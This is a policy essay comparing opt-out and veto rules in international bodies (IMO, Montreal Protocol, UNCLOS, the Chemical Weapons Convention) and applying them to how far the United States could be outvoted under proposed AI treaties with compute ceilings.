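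On 17 October the members voted to adjourn for a year instead of voting on the framework itself. Saudi Arabia proposed the adjournment and the United States supported it, and it passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April. Adoption would have required two thirds of the votes cast by parties to the annex, but an adjournment needed only a simple majority. The 127 countries counted also outnumber the annex's 108 parties, so some of them could not have voted on adoption.

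The United States therefore stopped a binding rule without holding a veto or a blocking share. It had allies, a procedural motion and the means to threaten retaliation. It is unclear from the vote how many governments yielded to threats and how many had doubts about the framework.

Shipping Telegraph reported that in March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework and use explicit acceptance for any replacement. The framework survived the next rounds of talks, and after one of them *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) described it as largely intact. But on 30 November the IMO extended its regular committee meeting into the day it had reserved for an adoption vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that some delegations were by then arguing that the annex could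 not lawfully contain mandatory payments.

The committee's meeting ended on 4 December with an outline for a new, weaker text. The outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with one set that would split into two at an unspecified later date. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects that might earn them a return, an idea Saudi Arabia and Iraq backed. Negotiations on the new text will begin in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

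The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that pushing the framework through at the expense of unity would have made it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since inspectors in national ports would have to enforce the framework. Still, most parties supported the original version and agreed to weaken it even though they had a procedure that would have let the Americans and Saudis stay out.

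### The ozone treaty has no such exit

By joining the Montreal Protocol, the United States accepted binding majority decisions without an opt-out. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but members can cut the permitted amount of a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but if they can't, two thirds of those voting can adopt one. It takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice and binds all of them, including those that voted no.

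The treaty also uses chambered voting, in which members form groups and a majority within one group can stop a decision. An adjustment needs a majority among the developing countries and another among the rest. The United States cannot block an adjustment alone, but it can if enough other industrial countries also oppose it. Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to include countries that together consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals, which gave large consumers like the United States more weight.

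The Senate approved the Protocol in 1988 by 83 to 0. The adjustment power was narrow, American companies were already developing substitutes, and the government believed the ozone layer was worth protecting. It also mattered that a country outside the treaty could undermine that protection by continuing to make the chemicals, or by attracting factories from countries that had stopped. The Protocol discourages this by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with non-members. A member can still leave by giving a year's notice once it has been under the treaty's limits for four years.

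Members have adopted every adjustment to date by consensus, so nobody knows how an American government would have reacted to one adopted over its opposition. The Senate's unanimous vote in 1988 is also a poor guide to how the Senate of 2026 would act.

The pesticide case mentioned earlier, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), arose from this treaty but not from an adjustment. The Protocol phases out methyl bromide but lets members exempt "critical uses". For 2005, the members allowed American farmers about 8,900 tonnes, of which about 7,700 could come from new production. They also agreed that users should draw on existing stocks where they could. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed too much new production because it had not properly accounted for those stocks.

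The court rejected the claim, calling the members' decisions side agreements that, without action by Congress, were "enforceable not through the federal courts, but through international negotiations". So the United States had no opt-out, but without such action federal courts would not enforce the decisions against American companies.

Congress can remove that protection. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals if the Protocol adopts a faster one. An adjustment made abroad can lead to an enforceable American regulation because Congress decided in advance that it should. The court did not have to rule on that arrangement. A sceptic assessing an AI treaty would need to read both the treaty and the American law that implements it.

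### When does one exit defeat the rule?

The cost of an opt-out to everyone else depends on who benefits when a state complies. Suppose 20 states consider a rule that costs each of them 10 to follow. (The units and figures are invented.)

If the rule is a technical standard that earns each follower 12 from its own trade, each state gains 2 by following it, whatever the others do, so a state that opts out mostly hurts itself. Aviation standards are often like this, which is one reason ICAO can so freely let states depart from its standards by notifying it of the differences.

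Now suppose that a state gives up 10 to comply with the rule, and that its compliance brings it only 2 but also brings 1 to each of the other 19 states. If all 20 comply, each ends up with 2 + 19 − 10 = 11. A state that opts out alone gives up nothing and still receives 19 from the others, so it gains 8 by leaving. The same holds for every state, but if they all opt out, they all get nothing. Cuts in pollution tend to have this structure. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions help because a state that expects to lose more than 8 in trade by leaving is better off staying.

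The third case is more fragile. Suppose the rule is worth 30 to each state if all 20 follow it, and nothing if even one does not. If all comply, each spends 10 and comes out 20 ahead. If one opts out, the other 19 have each spent 10 for nothing and will want to leave as well. A state could cause this without being selfish, because it doubts the danger or because its legislature fails to act in time.

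Few real rules fit one of these cases exactly, but the AI decisions that a body might take fall at quite different points.

| AI decision | Who gains most when a state complies | Effect if one state opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for test results | Its own companies, whose results others accept | Small |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Other countries, which learn about the fault | Moderate, or large if the state has leading laboratories |
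| Minimum safety tests before release | Users everywhere | Large if its untested models spread abroad |
| Ceiling on training compute | Everyone exposed to the most dangerous systems | Possibly fatal to the rule |

Testing standards appear twice because the term covers two things. One is a common format for reporting results, which is similar to an aviation standard. If the United States kept its own format, American companies might have to repeat some tests for foreign customers, but nobody else would be in danger. The other is a minimum test for dangerous abilities. A model that skipped this test in one country could be copied and used in all the others, especially if its developer published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

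If a country opted out of incident reporting, other countries would know less about AI incidents, though the remaining reports would still be useful. The body would lose very little if that country had no AI laboratories, but it would lose reports on many of the most capable systems if the United States opted out. Members could discourage opt-outs by sharing reports only with countries that supply them, but if the United States still opted out, they would be withholding safety warnings from the country where many of the affected systems run.

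A country that opts out of a training ceiling can endanger the rest if it has enough chips. If the ceiling exists because systems above it might escape control or help someone build a weapon, a single training run in that country could cause harm everywhere. Even if that never happened, a government that kept to the ceiling would fear falling behind one that did not. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to respect the 10^27 limit while the other's laboratories trained above it. A small country's opt-out would do little harm at first, but companies could later build data centres there.

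The people most worried about a hostile majority would presumably want an opt-out from the training ceiling above all, but that is also where an opt-out would harm the other members most. Negotiators could borrow the IMO's tonnage rule and provide that a ceiling takes effect for nobody if objections come from states holding, say, a third of the world's AI compute. On current estimates the United States would meet that threshold alone, so its right to opt out would amount to a veto.

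## Have such safeguards won over American opponents?

If Americans object to international bodies mainly because other countries could outvote them, a strong enough safeguard should change some minds in the Senate. Four treaties offer a rough test, because each created a body that can make binding decisions and gave the United States some protection against being outvoted.

| Treaty | What opponents feared | Protection against being outvoted | What the Senate did |
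|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant | Foreign governments sending Americans to war; six votes for the British Empire | Unanimity in the Council | Rejected it in 1919 and 1920 |
| UN Charter | American troops fighting without Congress's approval | Permanent-member veto | Approved it in 1945, 89 to 2 |
| Law of the Sea Convention, as changed in 1994 | Developing countries controlling seabed mining; foreign judges | Reserved seat, chambered voting, consensus on some matters | Never held a full vote |
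| Chemical Weapons Convention | Foreign inspectors in American factories; cheating by hostile states | Power to block amendments, but not inspections | Approved it in 1997, 74 to 26 |

The Senate doesn't consistently favor treaties with stronger safeguards. It easily approved the chemical weapons treaty, which gave the United States less control over decisions than the seabed rules did.

### The League and the six British votes

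President Woodrow Wilson thought the League's unanimity rule answered his critics' objections. In August 1919 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the League's Council could not even advise on the use of force without an American yes vote. But when the Council reported on a dispute, the votes of the countries involved didn't count, so the United States could not have vetoed a report on its own disputes.

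Critics also complained about the League's Assembly, where every member had one vote, as the treaty comparison by KEI (2024) records. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India joined separately from Britain, which gave the British Empire six votes to America's one. Senator Hiram Johnson of California proposed giving the United States six votes as well, but his proposal lost by two votes.

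Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the committee, preferred written reservations. One would have freed the United States from any League decision in which a country and its dominions had cast more than one vote between them. Another would have let Congress decide, case by case, whether to defend another member's territory. Wilson believed these terms would nullify the treaty and told Democrats to vote against it. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with the reservations and without them. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favour of joining with reservations, seven votes short of the required two thirds. Democrats cast 23 of the 35 votes against.

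So a majority of senators would have joined the League on Lodge's terms. They wanted protections that they wrote themselves and that Congress controlled, and a veto that Wilson's delegate would cast didn't give them that. About a dozen Republicans opposed the League in any form, and no voting rule was likely to change their minds.

### 1945 and 1997

The UN Charter let the United States veto even the use of force against itself. But in July 1945 senators worried more about whether an American delegate could commit troops without Congress's approval. President Truman promised in writing to seek that approval for any agreement to supply forces, and the Senate approved the Charter the next day. Senator Hiram Johnson, who had cast the only vote against it in committee, remained unpersuaded.

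The Charter would probably have failed without the veto. But the country had also just won the war in Europe, Democrats controlled the Senate, and leading Republicans had helped to negotiate the text. The veto applied to Security Council resolutions but not to judgments of the International Court of Justice, so when the Senate accepted the court's jurisdiction a year later, it made an exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Tom Connally, the senator who had torn up his copy of the Charter at San Francisco, added those words.

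The Chemical Weapons Convention offered the United States much less control. Its council of 41 members, with one vote each, can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Any country in the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 council members vote against it within 12 hours, and the country facing inspection can't vote. The United States can, however, block amendments, because they fail if any member votes no.

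Opponents, led by the Republican committee chairman Jesse Helms, argued that hostile states would cheat or stay out, and that inspectors would search American businesses and learn their secrets. They said little about being outvoted. The Senate answered with 28 conditions, one of which requires a search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner refuses consent. In 1998 Congress went further and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty.

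Staying out would also have been costly. The treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States, and it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American manufacturers wanted the country to join. The United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile. Twenty-nine of the 55 Republican senators voted in favour.

### Reagan's objections and the 1994 answer

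The law of the sea is the closest test, because negotiators rewrote the voting rules to meet American objections. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), finished in 1982, covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters. It also created the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. All members sit in the Authority's Assembly, and 36 also sit in its Council.

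American critics attacked the planned Council before the treaty text was finished. *Sea Law Treaty Sinks*, a 1981 column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, complained that the United States would have "one vote out of 36" over minerals gathered with American money and technology.

In January 1982 Reagan (1982) set six conditions for supporting the treaty. He wanted a decision-making role that reflected members' interests and financial contributions, and no amendment to take effect for the United States without the Senate's consent. He also asked for secure access to the minerals and no forced transfer of private technology. The conference adopted its text that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan (1982) refused to sign it, although he accepted the parts on navigation. The mining rules at the time would eventually have let three quarters of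 the members impose amendments on the rest.

A 1994 agreement, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/48/263*, addressed these objections. It scrapped compulsory technology transfer and the conference that could have imposed those amendments. It also reserved a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect, which was the United States. Wolfrum (1995) points out in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* that because the wording fixes the date, the seat doesn't pass to a country that later overtakes the United States.

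Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told the Senate in 2012 that she knew of no other body that reserved a permanent seat for one country alone, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has unique reserved seat on International Seabed Authority*. She overstated this a little, because another of the Authority's seats goes to the largest economy in Eastern Europe, which makes Russia's place about as safe.

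The agreement also introduced chambered voting. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters each have a four-member chamber. The developing countries in the other seats form a fourth chamber. The Nixon administration had suggested this kind of system in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the treaty.

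A few matters require consensus, including revenue sharing, the detailed rules for mining, and amendments to the mining part of the Convention. The United States could by itself block a decision on any of them.

### How many allies would Washington need?

The United States would sit in the four-member consumers' chamber. Blocking an ordinary decision of substance there takes a majority of three, so Washington would need two of the other members to join it. It could also block with 12 allies from anywhere in the Council, because 13 votes out of 36 prevent a two-thirds majority. Wolfrum expected developing countries to hold between 22 and 25 seats, which would leave at most 14 for everyone else.

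The rule for approving a mining plan is more favorable to the applicant. If the Authority's expert commission recommends the plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. An American company's plan would survive if one other member of the consumers' chamber sided with the United States. The same rule would make it very hard for the United States to stop a Chinese plan.

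The figures below assume that each of the other three members independently has the same chance of siding with the United States. (The chances are invented.)

| Chance that each other member sides with Washington | It blocks an ordinary decision through its chamber | It saves a recommended mining plan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 49% |

Much depends on the other three members. In recent years China, Italy, Japan and Russia have filled this chamber. If the United States took Italy's place, it would need the support of at least one of China and Russia to block an ordinary decision through the chamber, because adding only Japan's vote would not be enough. Its position would improve if China moved to the investors' chamber, but the United States could not insist on that.

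Supporters and critics both tended to exaggerate. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* quotes a claim that the United States could block "most substantive decisions". It could do so alone on finance and mining rules, but would need allies on much else. A critic quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* argues that a simple majority could label a decision procedural to avoid the two-thirds requirement. The Convention prevents this by applying the stricter voting rule when members disagree about the category, unless the Council decides otherwise under that same stricter rule.

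Steven Groves, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made a related mistake in the foundation's paper *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*. He warned that two thirds of the Council could reject an American application that the commission had recommended, but left out that rejection also requires a majority in every chamber.

### From a unanimous committee to 34 opponents

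The new rules won over some former opponents. Ken Adelman, who had campaigned abroad against the treaty for Reagan, later supported it. In UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, he lists "No decision-making without U.S. participation" among the improvements. The George W. Bush administration was also sceptical at first. John Bellinger, one of its senior lawyers, recalled in *Testimony of John B. Bellinger III* (2012) that it spent a year reviewing the Convention and concluded that the 1994 changes had met Reagan's concerns.

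It is less clear whether they would have satisfied Reagan himself. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his June 1982 diary, in which he recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Yet in public he had promised to support a treaty that met his conditions.

In 2004 the Republican-controlled Foreign Relations Committee approved the Convention unanimously, but the Republican majority leader, Bill Frist, had other priorities and never brought it to the floor. In 2007 the committee approved it again with four votes against, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, didn't schedule a vote either. Senator Richard Lugar recalled both episodes at a hearing on 14 June 2012 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 112-654*).

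At that hearing Groves argued that the American power to block decisions was narrow, and that every other Council member, "including my favorite member, Sudan", would have it too. Donald Rumsfeld, the former defence secretary who had represented Reagan in the campaign against the treaty, thought the word "veto" was misleading because the arrangement was more like consensus in NATO than the veto in the Security Council. In his written statement, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Prepared Testimony* (2012), Rumsfeld claimed that Sudan would have "just as much say as the United States". He was right about matters that need consensus. On other matters, Sudan would have no reserved seat and would need many more allies than the United States to control its chamber, which is much larger.

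Groves (2012) made a stronger argument about money in *The Law of the Sea*. He explained that members must pay the Authority a share of the value of oil and gas from the outer part of their continental shelves. The share starts at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and reaches 7 percent in the twelfth. On a lease that pays the US Treasury 12.5 percent, the Treasury would eventually keep only 5.5 percent. The United States could block a plan for distributing the money, but it would still have to pay. Bellinger replied that companies would not drill so far out without the legal certainty of the treaty, so whatever the Treasury kept would be a gain.

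Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator from Georgia, had asked a law student in his office whether the veto was real. The student had found a passage that seemed to let two thirds of the Assembly override an American objection. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, told Isakson that the passage came from the 1982 text. The 1994 agreement contains it too, but the next paragraph prevents the Assembly from deciding financial matters without a recommendation from the Council. Groves argued that the Assembly could act anyway if the Council deadlocked, which is hard to reconcile with that paragraph. Isakson asked both sides for a one-page explanation. About a month later, he had declared his opposition to the treaty.

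The exchange suggests that a safeguard can fail politically because it is too complicated. A senator can explain the Security Council veto to voters in a sentence, but the protection in the seabed Council depends on the kind of decision and on who sits in a four-member chamber. Even the committee's chairman misread part of it.

By July, 31 senators had signed a letter warning of a "supranational government", according to TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012). Isakson announced his opposition separately, and a letter from Portman and Ayotte (2012) on 16 July brought the total to 34. All were Republicans, as the Associated Press' *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* reported. They made up more than a third of the Senate, enough to block the treaty.

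The Navy and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had both supported the Law of the Sea Convention. It already had more than 160 members (Weiss, 2012, *Senate Panel Takes Up Law of Sea Treaty*). When Republicans blocked ratification, Senator James Inhofe called the result "Victory Day for U.S. sovereignty" (Lobe, 2012, *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now*). The full Senate has never voted on the Convention.

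### Was weighted voting the missing piece?

The record gives little support to Forethought's suggestion that the Seabed Authority lost the United States as a member because it would not adopt weighted voting. Reagan did ask for a role that reflected financial contributions, which could mean weighted votes. But the 1994 agreement did not include them, and the United States still signed it that July. President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention in October. The United States was then a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998. Two later presidents, one from each party, asked the Senate to approve the same voting rules.

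Portman and Ayotte don't ask for weighted votes in their letter either. They did complain that the United States could block only "some but not all actions" of the Authority. A large enough share of the votes might have addressed that complaint, but it would not have addressed their objections to the treaty's courts, which take up much more of the letter.

American policy has since moved further from the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 the responsible agency changed its rules so that a company could apply to explore and mine in a single step. Groves had recommended this route in 2012, arguing that the United States could rely on its own law and on agreements with other mining countries. The Authority and many of its members say that nobody may mine the international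 seabed without its permission.

If the United States had joined, it could have blocked mining rules it disliked, but it would have had to give up this independent route. American companies would have lost trade if the country had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States also has a strong position outside an AI body, because its companies can build advanced models without anyone's permission. A veto may therefore persuade few opponents unless membership also brings something they want, such as limits on Chinese training runs.

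Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a voting rule from everything else that changed. Lodge's Republicans controlled the Senate under a Democratic president. The Charter benefited from wartime unity. Republicans won the Senate a month after Clinton submitted the law of the sea treaty, and Helms, the new committee chairman, held no hearings on it. 2012 was a presidential election year, and Opinio Juris' *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012) noted that both Portman and Ayotte appeared to be on Mitt Romney's shortlist for vice-president. The cases also leave out treaties that presidents never submitted because they expected the Senate to reject them.

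### Objections that no voting rule can meet

Portman and Ayotte wrote that the real issue was "who will have the final say" over American rights at sea. The treaty's main court has 21 judges, with no seat reserved for an American. In some arbitrations the United States would choose two of the five arbitrators, but it would have a say over the deciding one only if it could agree with its opponent. The senators also feared that some judgments would become enforceable in American courts without any action by Congress. A seat on the Council would not protect the United States from these rulings.

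Other legal safeguards might have helped win over opponents. The committee's 2007 draft resolution would have made seabed judgments enforceable in the United States only through procedures that Congress set by law. Members can also exempt their military activities from the treaty's courts. A senior American officer assured the committee in 2012 that the United States would decide for itself what counted as military.

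Rumsfeld doubted this because the treaty doesn't define the term, and a later case supports him. In 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and claimed the exemption. In 2019 the court made its own preliminary judgment that the exemption did not apply and ordered Russia to release the ships.

Another problem is that an inspectorate's staff choose which sites to visit and how to describe what they find, and most of these choices never reach a vote. Members can control staff to some extent by appointing and dismissing their leaders. In 2002 John Bolton of the State Department led a US campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation. The members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A veto would not have helped the United States remove him, because it needed other members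 to vote for his dismissal.

A vote can stop some of the gradual growth in a body's powers. Groves complained that the Authority's exploration rules require a "precautionary approach" to the environment that appears in neither the Convention nor the 1994 agreement. The Council adopts such rules by consensus, so an American delegate could have blocked that clause. But the United States could not have vetoed the 2011 advisory opinion in which the court's seabed chamber said that countries sponsoring mining companies have a duty to apply the precautionary approach even in situations those rules don't cover.

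Some opponents dislike the body itself. Rumsfeld objected that it would regulate Americans without being politically accountable to them. Bolton argued in 2011 that the treaty would constrain the Navy and do nothing to settle China's claims at sea, and he signed a letter against it in 2012. The legal scholar Jeremy Rabkin was another prominent critic. Opinio Juris noted that the letter from Portman and Ayotte repeated most of his and Groves's objections.

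Later in 2012 the Senate rejected a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people, with 61 votes in favor and 38 against, five short of the two thirds needed. The committee that monitors the treaty can only make recommendations, yet many opponents called the treaty a threat to American sovereignty. The Trump administration's request that the G20 create no new AI institutions seems to reflect a similar dislike of international bodies.

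### The president casts the veto

The president decides how the United States uses its veto. The UN Participation Act of 1945 requires American delegates to vote as the president instructs. In December 2016 the Obama administration abstained on a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, which passed by 14 votes to 0. Two weeks later the House of Representatives voted 342 to 80 to condemn the resolution, but neither the House nor the next president could repeal it, because that would have required a new Council resolution.

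A veto may therefore do little to reassure a senator who distrusts a future president. Opt-outs have the same weakness. The Biden administration had supported the health amendments, and the second Trump administration could reject them only because the deadline for doing so had not yet passed.

The seabed rules also left Reagan's condition on amendments partly unmet. An amendment to the mining rules needs consensus in the Council, so the president's delegate could stop it. But if the delegate let it through and the Assembly approved it, the amendment would bind every member once three quarters had ratified it, so it could take effect for the United States without a Senate vote. The committee's 2007 draft resolution tried to close this gap by requiring the president to submit all but technical amendments to the Senate.

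The Senate had already done something similar with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An amendment to that treaty passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none vote against. It takes effect for all members once those that voted yes have all ratified it. If the American delegate abstained or stayed away, the amendment could bind the United States without American ratification.

One of the Senate's 28 conditions therefore requires an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote either yes or no. A no vote defeats the amendment. If the representative votes yes, the amendment still can't take effect for any country until the United States ratifies it, and the condition also requires the president to seek the Senate's consent before ratifying. The president still chooses how to vote, but can't let an amendment bind the country by abstaining.

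The Senate could attach a stricter condition to an AI treaty, such as requiring the United States to vote against any change in the compute ceiling that Congress had not approved. This might be difficult to enforce, since in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress against President Carter, who had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. The condition could also cause delays like those Congress has caused at the IMF.

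Negotiators would also have to decide where in the treaty to put the compute ceiling. The 1997 condition on the chemical weapons treaty covers formal amendments, but members can change technical parts of the treaty's annexes by a two-thirds vote, even if the United States objects. If an AI treaty had a similar procedure and put the ceiling in a technical annex, other countries could lower it without a formal amendment, and a condition like the 1997 one would not apply.

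## Could the United States be outvoted under the proposed AI agreements?

The United States could be outvoted under one published draft of an AI treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, but a simple majority of a 15-member council could change that limit, and the United States would have one vote and no veto.

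The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a different version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same wording but gives the United States and China a veto each. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a third design, in which a group of democracies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

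No government has proposed any of these texts. The people behind the website treaty admit that they are not well versed in international law, and Forethought expects many of its own specifics to be wrong, so some of the gaps described below are probably mistakes. They still matter because Forethought and MIRI wrote their drafts to be ready for governments to use if political opinion suddenly changed.

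### Who can change the ceiling?

The website treaty gives a council seat to each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's members elect ten more countries for two-year terms. If all 15 vote, eight can lower the ceiling, so the United States would need seven others on its side to block a cut. Ten council members make a quorum, and if only ten attend, six votes are enough to lower the ceiling.

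As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose the United States opposes a cut and each of the other 14 members independently has a 40 percent chance of supporting it. The cut then passes about 15 percent of the time. That rises to 40 percent if each member's chance of support is 50 percent, and to 69 percent if it is 60 percent. The new ceiling would have no expiry date, so it would bind the United States until a majority changed it again. A majority of the same size can also approve a surprise inspection or widen the definition of forbidden research.

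Amendments are harder to pass. Under *Article XIV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, any member of the treaty can defeat an amendment by voting against it, and changes to voting procedures count as amendments. The United States could therefore stop the others from abolishing this protection, but it could not give itself a veto in the council without every other member's consent. If the council recommends an amendment, members have 90 days to reject it, and silence counts as approval. The council can change the ceiling without an amendment, however, so the amendment rule would not let the United States block that change.

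Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a majority could not change that number. The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Other powerful states might join the council later, but under consensus they would gain vetoes of their own and the United States would keep its veto.

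The MIRI draft sets no quorum for the council, so under the usual meaning of consensus, China could decide alone if the United States boycotted a meeting. Scher and colleagues surely don't intend this, and a sentence requiring both countries to be present would prevent it.

Amendments to the MIRI draft take effect as soon as the council reaches consensus on them, without ratification. So other countries cannot amend the agreement over American opposition, but an American delegate acting on the president's instructions could accept a far-reaching amendment without a Senate vote. Senators familiar with the conditions the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably want similar conditions on this agreement.

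### Thirty days without a vote

Both the MIRI draft and the website treaty let the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, act alone if waiting would pose a security risk. The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days.

After that, the website treaty lets a majority of the council members present and voting keep the change, if the council has first tried for 24 hours to reach consensus. Emergency rules could therefore become permanent over an American objection. In the MIRI draft, the change lapses unless the council approves it, and the United States can refuse.

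The MIRI text is ambiguous about whether the United States could veto the change on the first day. One clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no time limit. In their notes, Scher and colleagues add that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". But the clause on emergencies provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for the period after that.

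The Director-General could bind the United States for thirty days if the emergency power overrides the general veto. Lawyers often let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and an emergency power would be of little use if either of two rival governments could cancel it within an hour. If the veto applies throughout, an emergency change would bind the United States only until an American delegate objected.

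The draft does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. The council can dismiss the Director-General, but this presumably requires consensus, so China could block a dismissal that Washington wanted. The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but does not define the word, so it is hard to be sure. A better text would let either government cancel an emergency change at once. If the drafters want to guarantee that each change can last the full month, they could forbid the Director-General to repeat an order without the council's approval.

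### Training runs that need a Chinese signature

For training runs, the emergency power adds less than it seems to, because the MIRI draft already lets China stop many American runs. The draft bans all runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had exceeded this limit by mid-2025. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach it in less than six hours.

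Below that limit and down to 10^22 operations, a training run can begin only after an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. Either can withhold approval or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The Chinese inspector could therefore stop a company in Texas from training a fairly small model. The United States could raise a dispute, but the council that hears disputes also needs Chinese agreement.

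Strictly speaking, nobody would have outvoted the United States, because it would have accepted this procedure when it joined. A senator who objects to foreign control over American companies would probably see little difference between this and being outvoted. The United States would have the same power over Chinese runs, and Scher and colleagues designed the agreement for two governments that do not trust each other.

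As with any veto, the effect depends on the default outcome.

| Decision under the MIRI draft | Who can stop it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently lowering the 10^24 ceiling | The United States or China | The ceiling stays at 10^24 |
| Raising the 10^24 ceiling | The United States or China | The ceiling stays at 10^24 |
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 | The American or the Chinese inspector | The run cannot start |
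| Selling equipment for making AI chips | The United States or China | The sale cannot go ahead |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | The United States or China | Only routine monitoring continues |
| Finding that a member broke the agreement | The United States or China | The council makes no finding |

The rule on chip-making equipment covers sales within a country as well as exports. An American company would need China's consent to sell such a machine to a factory in Arizona.

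The website treaty is milder on training runs. A planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days of receiving a report of it. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and the country concerned can only appeal to the Director-General or the council. An exemption for a larger run, such as one for medical research, needs the votes of two thirds of the council, so six of the 15 members could deny one to an American laboratory.

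### Strikes and exits

The most drastic measures in the MIRI draft need no prior vote. If there is credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to, any member may take "protective actions" against it. These include seizing chips, sabotage by hacking and military attacks on data centres. Except in emergencies, members should use them only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. Members also promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation or to retaliate for it.

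China could therefore attack an American data centre without asking the council, so an American veto there would not prevent the attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could block a finding that it was unjustified. The American promise not to retaliate would apply only if the attack had been necessary and proportionate, and the two governments would be unlikely to agree on that. The clause gives the United States the same right against China. Scher and colleagues also point out that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security, and they think that putting the threat in writing makes it a better deterrent.

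Leaving would not help much either. A member must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must send any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost around $500,000 in 2025) to a place the council approves, or permanently disable it. The same rule covers advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, the country could still face protective actions if it resumed forbidden work.

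A country would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave, so the right to leave would not be the insurance that Daßler and colleagues describe. Scher and colleagues propose these terms because one country's departure could restart the race that the agreement is meant to stop. The terms would make an American government's decision to join almost irreversible, and the original ceiling would matter far more than any later vote.

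### What does 52 percent buy?

Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States began with a majority of the votes. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval.

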